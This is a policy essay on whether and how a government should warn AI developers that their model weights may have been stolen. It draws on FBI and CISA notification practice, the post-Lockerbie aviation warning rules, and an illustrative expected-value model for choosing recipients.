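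Suppose developer B keeps its weights with a cloud company that sells a competing model. When the government sends the cloud company an indicator, the company could use it to protect its own weights a day before protecting B's. If the indicator then matches traffic on B's machines, the cloud company learns that B may have suffered a theft, perhaps before B does. It could use that knowledge when bidding against B for a customer that cares about security. As B's host, it already sees much of B's traffic, but the indicator would let it identify which connections were hostile.

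The conflict is greatest if the thief came in through the cloud provider's own systems. The provider would then be the first to learn of the match and have the most to lose from reporting it. It might face claims from B, and it would have an incentive to blame B's security.

These concerns justify safeguards but not the exclusion of cloud companies. A provider that misused a customer's security data would risk losing customers across its whole cloud business, which may be worth more than a small advantage in AI. Excluding cloud providers would also leave the filtering to carriers that cannot see inside the data center. The government could require a cloud provider to load each indicator for all customers at the same time and keep a log that outsiders can audit. Staff walled off from the provider's model business could send alerts directly to the affected developer, with a copy to CISA whenever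 the provider's own systems may be involved. Sending CISA a copy would change the privacy terms of ECS, so customers would have to agree to it in advance.

A developer that still did not trust its host could ask to hold the indicators itself, as an operational implementer could under ECS. It would then see the warnings, but it would need the secure facilities and cleared staff that the filtering model was designed to spare it. Vetting could take eight months, so the developer would have to apply well before anyone tried to steal its weights.

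## Should a government warn only the apparent victim?

A filter can't alert a developer that a thief has already copied its weights, so someone has to contact the developer directly. Warning only one company works well when the evidence clearly points to it. When the evidence is less clear, a victim-only rule can leave the real victim unwarned, and even rough odds of who the victim is can justify warning several developers. The FBI already warns companies that an attacker seems interested in, as well as confirmed victims.

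### The existing rules

In section 4 of *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (Executive Order 13636, 2013), President Obama told the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies promptly write unclassified reports of threats that "identify a specific targeted entity". The order also requires a process for delivering each report rapidly to that entity. The order is mainly about critical infrastructure, but its wording on unclassified reports is broad enough to include an AI developer. Classified versions go only to critical infrastructure companies authorized to receive them.

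The Justice Department has a separate duty under victims' rights law. Its guidelines require investigators to identify and notify crime victims unless doing so would interfere with an investigation. The FBI's cyber policy goes further, but it is unclear how much. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process* (2019), agents must consider notifying a victim even when that may interfere with an investigation. EPIC's *FBI Victim Notification Procedures ‘Unreliable’ and ‘Incomplete’* (2019) describes procedures under which the FBI should notify victims despite such interference. Yet the audit also describes a policy of notifying victims promptly to the extent that this does not interfere with investigations or intelligence operations. A developer therefore can't count on prompt notice if the FBI is still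 watching the thief.

Before the FBI warns a company, the unit that coordinates cyber incidents rates the severity, and a supervisor at headquarters decides whether to notify the company. An agent from the local field office then makes contact, preferably in person, and often asks for the company's logs and for permission to monitor the intruder on its systems. The company can refuse unless the FBI has a subpoena or other legal process.

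CISA runs a narrower program that warns organizations after ransomware attackers have entered their networks but before the attackers encrypt or steal data. CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023) credits security researchers, infrastructure providers and threat intelligence companies with helping to build the program.

### How many warnings go out

Federal agents told more than 3,000 American companies in 2013 that hackers had broken into their systems. The FBI delivered about 2,000 of those warnings in person or by phone, according to Brookings' *What Federal Cyber Breach Notifications Really Mean for Business*. The Press Herald reported that the recipients ranged from local banks to large defense contractors. By December 2017, the government's tracking database held 20,803 victim notifications, including some carried over from older systems.

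By August 2025 the FBI had notified at least 600 organizations that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group best known for breaking into telephone companies, was interested in their systems, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025). CISA sent more than 1,200 ransomware warnings in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the total since late 2022 had reached 4,300 by August 2025. These figures count different things, so they don't form a trend, but agencies that send thousands of warnings could easily contact a handful of AI developers.

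Sending so many warnings required few staff. One CISA employee, David Stern, sent all the ransomware notices. He resigned in December 2025 after the Department of Homeland Security ordered him to move to another agency or quit. CISA said the program was continuing, but people familiar with it told Cybersecurity Dive that it had relied on Stern's relationships with the researchers who supplied the tips.

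CISA estimates that the notices have saved victims more than $9 billion, though that figure depends on guesses about attacks that never happened. Still, ransomware suits a victim-only rule unusually well because the tip identifies a particular network, the owner can act within hours, and the worst damage has yet to occur. A report that a foreign military unit holds somebody's model weights may have none of these advantages.

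### What the 2019 audit found

The inspector general's audit is the most detailed public evidence on how FBI warnings work in practice. The auditors focused on November 2014 to December 2017. They interviewed 51 FBI officials, visited six field offices, and heard from 14 organizations that had received warnings.

Seven of the 14 organizations said that at least one warning had arrived too late, or with too little detail, to be useful. One company heard about an intrusion nine months after it happened. The agent gave it thorough information, but the company struggled to find logs that old and had to hire an outside firm. In another case, the FBI contacted the wrong person. This sample is too small to give a reliable failure rate, and many of the organizations spoke highly of the FBI. Thirteen said they volunteered information to their local field office.

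Secrecy caused some of the delays. Agents had to ask other agencies to downgrade classified details before passing them on, and they had to wait when another agency was protecting a victim's identity. Intelligence agencies can mask the names and internet addresses of American companies in their reports, so the FBI agent delivering a warning may not know at first whom to call. Masking could also delay a warning about stolen weights, even if the analysts who wrote the report knew whose weights they were.

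The FBI also could not tell whether it had notified every victim. Of 31 field agents interviewed, 29 did not use the type of request that would have flagged a notification for entry in the tracking database, and five had never heard of it. In at least 61 entries, the notification date was earlier than the date the incident was observed. The Department of Homeland Security apparently did not enter most of its own warnings in the database. Because the records were incomplete and inaccurate, two agencies could warn the same company, or a company could receive no warning from either.

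Some agents had a reason to keep poor records, because identifying a company as a victim in the case file could trigger a letter about its legal rights. One agent told the auditors that he avoided doing so because the letter might scare a company out of letting the FBI monitor its network. The FBI's aim of helping the victim can conflict with its aim of collecting intelligence from the victim's systems.

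The Hill's *DOJ watchdog* reported that the Justice Department accepted all 13 recommendations. The FBI agreed to add guidance on timeliness, specify the minimum a warning must contain, and work with the NSA to speed up requests for unclassified information. It also planned to replace the database with a new system, CyNERGY. The auditors saw only a demonstration and expected some problems to remain because staff would still have to enter data by hand.

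There is little public evidence on whether warnings now arrive sooner. In February 2026, Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, said cooperation with the telecommunications industry had improved since Salt Typhoon, according to CyberScoop (2026). He was assessing his own agency's work with an industry it has dealt with for decades.

The agents who spoke to the auditors agreed that a useful warning contains the affected internet addresses, the dates of the activity, something to search for in the logs, and an unclassified tear line. In the five-developer case, the agency could probably write a tear line but has none of the other items. A developer could still compare the foreign files with its own, check who had access to the weights and change its credentials, but it wouldn't know when or where to look for an intruder.

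### A duty to warn about killing but not about theft

American intelligence agencies have a stronger duty to warn when lives are at stake. Intelligence Community Directive 191, *Duty to Warn*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in July 2015, applies when an agency has credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The agency must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting the victim. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans, and it includes threats to a place of business. If an agency knew that a foreign service planned to kidnap a developer's chief scientist, it would have to warn the scientist or the company. The directive would not require the agency to tell the company that the same service was stealing its model weights.

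An agency can waive the duty, for example if the victim already knows, or if a warning would unduly endanger sources or operations. But the directive makes it harder to stay silent by default:

- If it is unclear whether a threat meets the threshold and no ground for a waiver applies, the agency should warn.
- The senior officer who decides on a waiver should not be the one who confirms that the information is credible and specific.
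- The agency must keep a record of its reasons for not warning.

Nobody can sue to enforce any of this.

*How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (emptywheel, 2015) suggested that the directive might also cover serious hacks of companies, because the NSA had secretly read "serious bodily harm" to include threats to property. The directive's text doesn't support this, since it defines serious bodily injury as an injury that creates a substantial risk of death or causes serious, permanent disfigurement or impairment. The directive also covers only impending threats, and a thief may have copied the weights months ago.

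The nearest equivalents for stolen technology are the executive order and the Justice Department's guidelines. William Blier said in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Message from the Deputy Inspector General* (2019) that law and department policy require officials to identify and notify victims. But the guidelines apply to Justice Department personnel, and an intelligence agency may be the first to learn of a stolen model. Section 4 of the order does apply to intelligence reporting, but it includes no guidance on resolving doubtful cases and doesn't require a senior officer to justify withholding a report.

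The government could extend those parts of Directive 191 to stolen model weights. An agency could still withhold a warning to protect a source, but a named official would have to make that decision and record the reason.

### The case for telling nobody else

A warning reveals something about what the government can see. A developer told that a particular military unit has its weights may infer that an American agency can read the unit's messages or get into its computers. Telling only one company confines that inference to a few people. Telling more people makes a leak more likely, though how much more depends on who they are.

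Secrecy also helps while the intruder is still inside the victim's network. The FBI may be monitoring the intruder with the victim's consent, or through secret intelligence surveillance. Agents told the auditors that even a duplicate notice from another agency could spook a cooperating victim or compromise that surveillance. If four other developers began searching for the same intruder, the intruder might notice and disappear.

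The victim has its own reasons for wanting the warning kept private. Customers may leave a developer whose weights were stolen, and a rival that knew of the theft could mention it in a sales pitch. A developer that expected the FBI to tell its competitors would also be less willing to hand over logs or let agents monitor its network, and it might not report the next breach.

These are mainly arguments against sharing the victim's name and the account of the theft. They are much weaker against sharing indicators, which an agency can send to other developers separately.

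### When the government has missed a victim

If a government warns only apparent victims, it will miss the victims it hasn't identified. In December 2024, American officials said that Salt Typhoon had compromised at least eight telecommunications companies. Fortune (2024) reported that they identified a ninth after giving companies guidance on how to search their networks for the hackers. Had the government contacted only the eight companies it knew about, the ninth might have stayed unaware. One company is weak evidence, but CyberScoop also reported that American information sharing had led to further revelations about victims.

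The FBI's Salt Typhoon warnings went beyond confirmed victims. The FBI told at least 600 organizations that the group was interested in them, while Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* put the number of American organizations affected at roughly 200. The 600 may include foreign organizations, so the difference does not show how many recipients had not been breached. But the FBI calls the companies in its database "targeted entities", a term that includes those an attacker may have targeted without getting in. Under existing practice, the FBI could therefore approach a developer as a possible target without claiming that the developer had lost anything.

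### When someone else holds the weights

It may also be unclear who counts as the victim. In a computer intrusion case, the FBI notifies the owner or operator of the computer at the point of compromise. If a thief copies a developer's weights from a rented data center, that could mean the cloud company that owns the machines. The Justice Department's guidelines define a victim as someone who has suffered direct physical, emotional or financial harm, which suggests that the developer is the victim. Both companies could qualify, but an agent whose request names only one may call only that one.

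If the agency warns only the cloud company, the developer must rely on its host to pass on the warning, and the host may sell a competing model. The host may also not know what was stolen, since a customer's model weights can look like any other large files. If the agency warns only the developer, the developer may search its own network, find nothing and conclude that the warning was wrong, even though the intruder may never have entered that network. The same problem arises when an outside firm that tests the model or adapts it for customers keeps a copy.

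A sensible victim-only rule would therefore cover the company that owns the weights and any company that holds a copy the thief might have taken. The agency should usually warn the owner first, because the owner knows where the copies are and can tell the agency whom else to call. If the agency already suspects that the holder's own systems were breached, or if the intruder is still active, it should contact both companies at once.

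### Whom to tell in the five-developer case

The agency estimates the chance of ownership at 50 percent for A, 20 for B, 15 for C, 10 for D and 5 for E, so warning only A has a 50 percent chance of missing the true victim.

Suppose that warning the true owner is worth 100 points and that each company warned adds 8 points of harm, counting the risk to the source, the chance that rivals misuse the news, and the time spent on a search. If a company has probability *p* of being the owner, warning it is worth 100*p* − 8 points on average. That is positive whenever *p* is above 8 percent, so the agency should warn A, B, C and D.

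| Companies told | Chance that the owner hears | Average net value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 42 |
| A and B | 70% | 54 |
| A, B and C | 85% | 61 |
| A, B, C and D | 95% | 63 |
| All five | 100% | 60 |

Most of the improvement over a victim-only rule comes from B and C, which together add 19 points. D adds only 2, and E would subtract 3.

The points are invented, but the answer stays the same over a range of values. The agency should tell the same four companies if the downside of telling each one is anywhere from 5 to 10 points. At 12 it should leave out D, and at 25 it should tell only A. The value of the warning matters just as much. If the theft is so old that the owner's logs are gone, a warning might be worth 50 points instead of 100, which would raise the threshold to 16 percent, and only A and B would qualify.

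Doubt about whether a theft occurred also narrows the list. If there is a 30 percent chance that the files are something other than stolen weights, such as a model that the foreign unit distilled, every developer's probability of being the victim falls by 30 percent. This puts D at 7 percent, just below the threshold.

The calculation also assumes that a warning is worthless to a company whose weights are safe. This is probably wrong, because the same intruder may be targeting other developers. If the warning were worth even 4 points to a company that doesn't own the stolen weights, telling E would also be worthwhile. In this case the agency has little to tell such a company, because it doesn't know how the theft happened, but a report with technical details could easily be worth more than 4 points.

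The example also assumes that each recipient adds the same amount of harm. Suppose instead that most of the harm comes from any rival knowing, so that telling the first company after A does 24 points of harm and telling the others adds none. Adding B alone would then lose 4 points, so an official who considered one company at a time would stop at A. Adding all four would gain 26. When the harm from telling one company depends on which others are told, the official has to compare whole groups of recipients. If each new recipient made a leak much more damaging than the last, the best group would be smaller.

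The agency might do better by telling the developers one at a time. It could ask A to compare the foreign files with its own weights, and ask B only if they didn't match. If each comparison gave a clear answer, the agency would find the owner after telling two companies on average. This would subtract an average of 16 points, leaving a net value of 84, compared with 63 for telling four companies at once. The owner would wait an average of one round to hear, so this approach is better if each round of waiting reduces the value by less than 21 points.

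This works only if the agency has enough of the stolen files to compare and is willing to show them to a developer. The developer also has to answer quickly and honestly, which it may not want to do if the answer is embarrassing. A few days' wait may do little harm if the theft is long over, but if the intruder may still be copying files, the agency should tell all four at once.

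## Should a government warn every frontier developer?

Telling every developer makes sense for a general warning about what to look for, but not for every detail of a suspected theft. In the five-developer case, telling all five scored 60 points, slightly less than the 63 for telling the likeliest four. But an agency that distrusts its own estimates has a good reason to tell everyone, because the score of 60 doesn't depend on the analysts' odds. As long as the owner is one of the five, telling everyone is certain to reach it, which earns 100 points, minus 40 for telling five companies. If the analysts were wrong and each developer was equally likely to be the owner, telling A alone would score only 12 points and telling four would score 48.

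The rule works only if it covers the company that owns the weights. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance that the owner falls outside the definition lowers the score by 10 points. The result therefore depends heavily on how the government defines a frontier developer, and also on what it tells those developers. The United States has dealt with both problems before, in civil aviation.

### The warning before Lockerbie

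On 5 December 1988, an anonymous caller told the American embassy in Helsinki that a Finnish woman would carry a bomb onto a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent a bulletin to American airlines four days later, and the State Department relayed it to embassies. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), the bulletin was only for airlines and airport security staff, and nobody could pass it on without the FAA security director's approval.

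The embassy in Moscow posted the substance of the warning anyway. *Pan Am 103 and the Birth of No Double Standard* (Gilbert, 2023) reprints the notice, which said that the FAA could not yet assess the information's reliability and left travelers to decide whether to change their plans. Gilbert was the embassy's press attaché, and his office made sure the notice was displayed in the cafeteria, where American reporters and businesspeople could read it. A week later, on 21 December, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103, which had started in Frankfurt, over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The next day, an American television network broadcast pictures of the notice.

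The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990) found little support for the view, which many people had formed, that the government had warned only its own staff. The notice had been available to the whole American community in Moscow, about 2,000 people. The Los Angeles Times had reported that a dozen embassy employees apparently changed their travel plans, but the commission could find only one traveler who did so because of the notice, a civilian who had not been booked on Flight 103. The State Department testified that 31 government personnel died on the plane. The call was a hoax. The Finnish police had quickly recognized this, but the embassy staff who posted the notice said they did not learn it until April 1989.

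The commission nevertheless condemned selective warning. It argued that officials should either limit threat information to the people who need it to counter the threat or make it public, and that "there can be no middle ground". Because the government controls who receives the information, anyone left out can suspect that officials excluded them deliberately. That suspicion left the victims' families very bitter, even though hardly anyone had benefited from the notice.

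### The rule Congress adopted

Congress restricted selective warning in the *Aviation Security Improvement Act* (1990). Under the current text, *Information about threats to civil aviation* in the U.S. Code, officials may warn some potential travelers and not others only if the threat applies only to the travelers they warn.

The law lets officials decide not to tell any passengers about a threat. In deciding, they have to consider how specific and credible the information is, whether security staff can counter the threat, whether publishing it would expose intelligence sources, and whether passengers could do anything to protect themselves. They must also keep the number of people with access to threat information as low as they can without weakening security.

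The State Department chose to apply similar rules to other dangers abroad, such as terrorism and crime. Under its *Consular Information Program, Messages for U.S. Citizens, and the No Double Standard* (2012), an embassy that wants to warn its own staff should consider whether the danger also affects private American citizens and, if it does, ask for permission to tell them too.

Threats to particular people or companies are an exception. If attackers are targeting one company's employees, for example, the department would normally tell only that company.

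The same test works when someone steals model weights. If a thief took B's weights by bribing one of its engineers, the threat may concern B alone. If the thief used a flaw in a cloud service that B shares with C and D, all three are at risk. If the agency doesn't know whose weights they are or how the thief got them, it can't rule out any of the five. The exception therefore supports a victim-only rule when the evidence is good and an all-developer rule when it is poor.

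### AI developers are more like airlines than passengers

The aviation ban on selective notice gives limited support for warning every AI developer, because it protects travelers, and a developer that receives a warning is more like an airline. The government warns airlines because they can search bags and question passengers, and the ban does not require it to give every airline the same information. After Lockerbie, according to the commission, the FAA's mandatory security instructions applied to "affected" airlines, so the agency still had to decide which airlines a threat affected.

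The moral argument also differs. Travelers who know about a bomb threat can decide whether to risk their lives, and it is hard to justify giving that choice only to government employees. A developer that is not warned may lose a very valuable asset, but the harm is mostly commercial and to national security. The closest counterparts to the travelers are the developer's customers and the public, and warning every developer would not inform them.

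One practical reason not to warn every developer about an unconfirmed theft is that the warning could leak, and the supposed victim could lose customers over a theft that never happened. In December 1989, someone made an anonymous bomb threat against a Northwest Airlines flight from Paris to Detroit. After the threat leaked to the Swedish press, the airline confirmed it and offered to rebook passengers. Only a small fraction of the roughly 130 people with reservations took the flight, which arrived safely. A private notice to all developers that names no victim would avoid most of this harm.

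The aviation practice of asking who could be affected before asking who is important does carry over. If A and E use the same vulnerable software, an official who warns only A because it is the largest developer has no better justification than an embassy that warns only its own staff.

### What the White House has promised AI companies

The April 2026 White House memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, comes close to promising that the government will warn all developers about this one kind of threat. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the government would share intelligence about distillation campaigns with American AI companies, including the tactics used, and help them develop defenses, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

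It is unclear which companies this covers. Axios referred to "U.S. AI companies", Bloomberg Law to "US-based developers", and the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) to American AI companies. These groups overlap but differ. The California office of a French developer is based in the United States, but officials might not consider it an American company. A firm that builds a customer service tool on another company's model is an AI company but has no frontier model to protect.

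The agencies avoided the problem by publishing their September advisory, which any company could read. OffSeq's *US agencies warn China is systematically extracting frontier AI capabilities*, a summary by a threat information service, says the agencies matched the tactics to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. They also described techniques they considered new, such as evading regional restrictions and abusing subscriptions.

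But the advisory came late. It dates the campaigns to late 2024, and the agencies published it in September 2026, 138 days after the memorandum. Developers had already made public accusations in February. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and that Anthropic had attributed 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI. The advisory named those three companies and three others. The government may have briefed some developers privately in the meantime, but a developer that relied on public warnings would have learned half the names from a competitor seven months before the advisory.

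Congress may make such publication routine. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require the government to assess these attacks and publish a list of those responsible, according to Just Security. The bill would also authorize sanctions against them. Because everyone can see a public list, officials don't have to define a frontier developer.

Public warnings work well for distillation, but they would be a poor way to tell developers that a foreign military unit holds stolen weights. The unit would learn that American intelligence had found the weights, and might move the files or hunt for the source. The government has to send that kind of warning privately, and it needs a rule for who receives it.

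### Who counts as a frontier developer?

Existing laws provide definitions, although legislators wrote them to decide which companies have safety duties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

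The difference is large enough to matter. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

A developer whose largest model was this size would be above the European line but well below California's.

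A computing threshold is only a rough guide to what a thief would want. A small laboratory might find a cheap way to train a strong model, and that method could be more valuable than the weights of a larger but older model. Distillation also weakens the link between computing power and capability. According to Defense One, the White House memorandum said that distilled models can appear to match the originals on some tests "at a fraction of the cost".

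Revenue is a worse test for this purpose. A new laboratory can spend billions of investors' dollars on training before it sells much, and its model's weights would be worth stealing as soon as training finished. It might also have fewer security staff than an established company, and so need the warning more. A revenue threshold makes sense for a law that imposes paperwork, because small companies may struggle to complete it, but receiving a warning takes much less work.

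These two approaches, and a third in which any American developer can register for warnings, would treat several kinds of company differently. The table assumes officials apply each test literally.

| Company | California's computing test | "U.S. AI companies" | Register open to American developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer above 10^26 operations | In | In | In, if it registers |
| American startup below 10^26 | Out | In | In, if it registers |
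| French developer above 10^26 | In | Out | Out |
| Chinese developer above 10^26 | In | Out | Out |
| American cloud company that only stores weights | Out | Unclear | Out, unless the rules admit it |

Any definition based on who trained a model could exclude the hosts in the last row. A host may be the only company that can see the intruder, so the government should be able to add hosts when the evidence involves their systems.

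The government could also warn every developer above a low computing threshold and let officials add companies below it, provided they recorded their reasons. Adding a company is much less open to abuse than removing one. Adding a small laboratory by mistake may cause a little unnecessary work, but an official who can remove a developer could use that power to punish it for a policy dispute.

### Foreign and open-weight developers

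A definition based only on computing power would require an American agency to warn DeepSeek if its training passed the threshold, even though the NSA, FBI and CISA accuse it of copying American models. No government would do this, so an all-developer rule needs a limit by nationality. The simplest limit would cover companies based in the country and exclude those that a hostile government controls.

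Whether to warn a French developer such as Mistral is a harder decision. Mistral could own the stolen weights or be the same intruder's next target, and the United States has no obvious interest in letting a foreign military steal from a company in an allied country. But an American agency may be unwilling to reveal secret intelligence to a foreign company it knows little about.

Instead of warning Mistral directly, the US government could tell the French government, which could then warn the company. The June 2026 White House memorandum provides some basis for this. It orders the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, and the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. The order to collect information also makes it more likely that American intelligence will come across a stolen model. Going through the French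 government would take longer, and French officials would have to decide whom to tell in France, but they would know the company and have some authority over it.

If the agency has strong evidence that Mistral is the victim, it should warn the company quickly, as it would an American one. The American duty to warn people about planned killings already covers foreigners.

Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, also need warnings about intruders. A report of copied weights often won't concern them because their weights are already public, but they may also have unreleased models, training methods and customer data that an intruder could steal. An intruder could also tamper with a model before its release and so reach everyone who downloads it.

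Before it warns anyone, the agency can also compare the foreign files with published weights, without contacting any developer. If the files match a public model, there was no theft. If they are a close variant of one, the foreign unit probably adapted it legally or at least openly. This check would remove one cause of false alarms with almost no effort.

### Joining a center or signing up for a register

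The government could leave the choice of recipients to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body through which companies exchange threat information. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to promote the sharing of information on AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors.

That purpose suggests a broad membership. Power companies, banks and hospitals use AI and need to know if someone finds a way to manipulate it, but they can't do much about the theft of a developer's weights. An AI-ISAC would be a good channel for a warning about a flaw in a widely used model. It would need a subgroup of developers and hosts for reports of stolen weights, and officials would again have to define who belonged.

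The State Department tried a simpler approach in the 1980s. Its Overseas Security Electronic Bulletin Board carried unclassified reports on crime and terrorism and was open to any enterprise incorporated in the United States that did substantial business abroad. Officials did not have to decide whether a company was important enough to receive the reports. Companies paid $250 for the software but nothing to use the service.

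The commission objected that individual travelers could not use the board. In the months before Lockerbie, the board had carried news that the West German police had arrested members of a Palestinian group and found bombs hidden in radio cassette players, the same kind of device that later destroyed Flight 103. The information came from unclassified sources, including the press, but the board gathered it in one place for businesses. The commission recommended giving the public access, and the 1990 act included a section on the board.

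To join a similar register for AI, a developer would have to show that it is based in the country, trains its own models, and has someone on call at night. This would admit startups that a computing threshold would exclude. But some companies would never sign up, as the Pentagon's program for defense contractors shows, and a hostile state could register through an American shell company. An open register is therefore best suited to warnings that would do little harm if the wrong people received them. The government could enroll the largest developers itself, since there are few of them, and let the others apply.

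### False alarms

If an agency warned every developer about every rumor, developers would soon stop paying attention. Between 1980 and 1989, the FAA recorded 6,322 bomb threats against American aircraft, according to the commission. None led to an explosion, and the only device anyone found was a fake. The commission thought publicizing all such threats would encourage more of them and teach the public to ignore warnings.

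These figures are a better argument for filtering warnings than for warning fewer companies. The FAA received about 20,000 cables and other intelligence reports a year, and in 1988 it turned them into 27 security bulletins. After Lockerbie, it also separated urgent warnings from background information. It used security directives to tell airlines to take specific steps, and information circulars to tell them about developments that might matter later. In 1989 it issued 11 directives, including eight under the old name, and 22 circulars.

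AI developers could easily handle a few dozen notices a year if the urgent ones were clearly marked. Intelligence about model theft also differs from an anonymous phone call, because the agency has usually obtained it from people who did not want the agency to have it. The intelligence may still be wrong, but someone who has stolen a model has no reason to flood the authorities with reports of the theft.

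### Vague warnings

Removing classified details makes a warning safer to distribute but can leave little that recipients can use. Airlines complained to the commission that the FAA's notices were too vague. The commission agreed that notices sometimes lost important details when officials removed classified material.

A warning can be vague about the threat and still be clear about what to do. In December 1989, the State Department announced that terrorists might be planning attacks in Western Europe or possibly West Africa. The commission thought that such announcements would have been more valuable with some guidance for the public, however general. In the five-developer case, the agency could tell all five that a foreign state may hold an American developer's model weights, and ask them to:

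- stop deleting logs immediately;
- list everyone and every system with access to the weights, including outside hosts;
- search for large transfers and unusual logins;
- change the credentials that give access to the weights;
- call a named official if they find anything, or to arrange a comparison with the foreign files.

The first step requires few resources and could preserve the only evidence of how the thief got in. None of the steps requires the agency to say which military unit has the files or how the agency knows. General guidance also helped find the ninth telephone company breached in the Salt Typhoon case.

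An intruder still inside one of the networks might notice developers responding to the general notice, so it may be right to delay the notice briefly when the FBI is watching such an intruder.

### Companies that receive a warning and don't act

Before the Lockerbie bombing, the FAA sent airlines a bulletin about the radio cassette bomb found in West Germany, which was a more relevant warning than the famous Helsinki call. The FAA cautioned that the device would be hard to detect by X-ray and told airlines to rigorously match every bag to a passenger on the plane. Months earlier, Pan Am had stopped matching or searching bags transferred from other airlines and was only X-raying them. The commission found that Flight 103 may have carried one such bag that belonged to nobody on board.

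The commission could not say for certain that stricter checks would have stopped the bomb, and Pan Am claimed that an FAA official had approved its use of X-rays, which the official denied. But the airline had received a warning about this kind of bomb, with sensible advice, and had not changed how it handled those bags. The FAA had no way to make airlines act on its bulletins, or even to check whether they had received them.

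The agency later fixed this by requiring airlines to acknowledge each security directive in writing within 24 hours and document what they had done within 72 hours. An agency that warns AI developers could ask for the same as a condition of being on its list, even if it had no power to order them to search their systems. It would phone any developer that did not reply within a day. A developer without the staff to search its logs could say so and ask for help, which would be more useful than removing it from the list for being too small to act.

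### A general version for all and details for a few

Most of these objections are weaker if the agency sends two versions of the warning. Every developer receives the general notice and the list of steps, but only the developers most likely to own the foreign files receive details such as the size of the files, the structure of the model and samples of its output.

Suppose that the general notice is worth 60 points to the true owner, compared with 100 for the full version, and adds 1 point of harm for each recipient instead of 8. Sending a company the full version instead of the general notice then adds 40*p* − 7 points, where *p* is the probability that the company is the owner. This is positive when *p* is above 17.5 percent, so the agency should give the details to A and B and the general notice to C, D and E.

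| Who receives what | Average net value |
|---|---|
| General notice to all five | 55 |
| Full warning to all five | 60 |
| Full warning to A, B, C and D, nothing to E | 63 |
| Full warning to A and B, general notice to the rest | 69 |

The advantage depends on how companies respond to the general notice. If they mostly ignored it, so that it was worth only 20 points to the owner, the agency would do best to give the full warning to A, B, C and D. The score would again be 63, whether or not E received the general notice. Clear instructions and a required reply make the general notice worth sending.

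Issuing two versions of the warning also makes officials choose who gets the details, a decision that an all-developer rule was meant to avoid. They can choose by how likely each company is to be the owner, as in this example, but they may be tempted to choose the companies they trust.

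## Should a government warn only the firms it trusts?

It makes sense to give trusted companies more detail or warn them first, but a lack of trust is rarely a good reason to withhold a warning from a company that may be the victim. Officials who say they trust a company may mean that it keeps secrets well or that it is in favor with the White House, but only its record of keeping secrets helps predict how it would handle a warning. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a company can lose officials' trust for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

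### What "trusted" can mean

A company handles a warning safely if it acts on the warning and keeps the contents from the attacker and its own sales staff. Officials might use any of six tests to predict whether a company will do this.

| Test of trust | What it shows about handling a warning | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Proven security | An intruder is less likely to read the warning | Weakly defended companies, which need it most |
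| Cleared staff | Investigators have vetted the people who read it | Companies whose best engineers are foreign citizens |
| Domestic ownership | A hostile government has less power to demand it | Developers in allied countries |
| A record of keeping confidences | The company has handled similar secrets well | New companies, which have no record |
| A government contract | The company may have signed enforceable terms | Companies that sell only to the public |
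| Political favor | Nothing | Critics of the government |

If a thief has copied a developer's weights, the developer's security has probably failed, so a strict security test would exclude the developer just when it needs the warning. Security is a better guide to how an agency should deliver a warning than to whether it should send one. An official can visit a company with weak security instead of sending an email that the intruder may read.

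A record of keeping confidences is the best evidence that a firm can be trusted, but warnings about model theft are probably too rare for most developers to build one. An agency could start by sending newcomers less sensitive warnings and checking whether the contents leak.

The useful part of a contract is the confidentiality agreement, which a company can sign without selling the government anything. Requiring a purchase contract as well adds little secrecy and gives the officials who buy AI services a say in who receives warnings.

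Ownership is the strongest reason to exclude a company altogether, because a hostile government could order a company it controls to hand over the warning. The US government has restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, lawyers Howard and Lerman (2026) called this the latest sign that supply-chain security powers are becoming an important tool. But the government has also used such powers against Anthropic, an American company.

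### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is the newest group of companies that exchange security information with the US government. It is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code that an attacker could exploit, and does not deal with stolen model weights. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, and the White House announced it on 14 July. AI models now find flaws so quickly that companies and agencies risk scanning the same code and fixing the same problems twice. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, has the clearinghouse coordinate the scanning, confirm that flaws are real, and help decide which to fix first.

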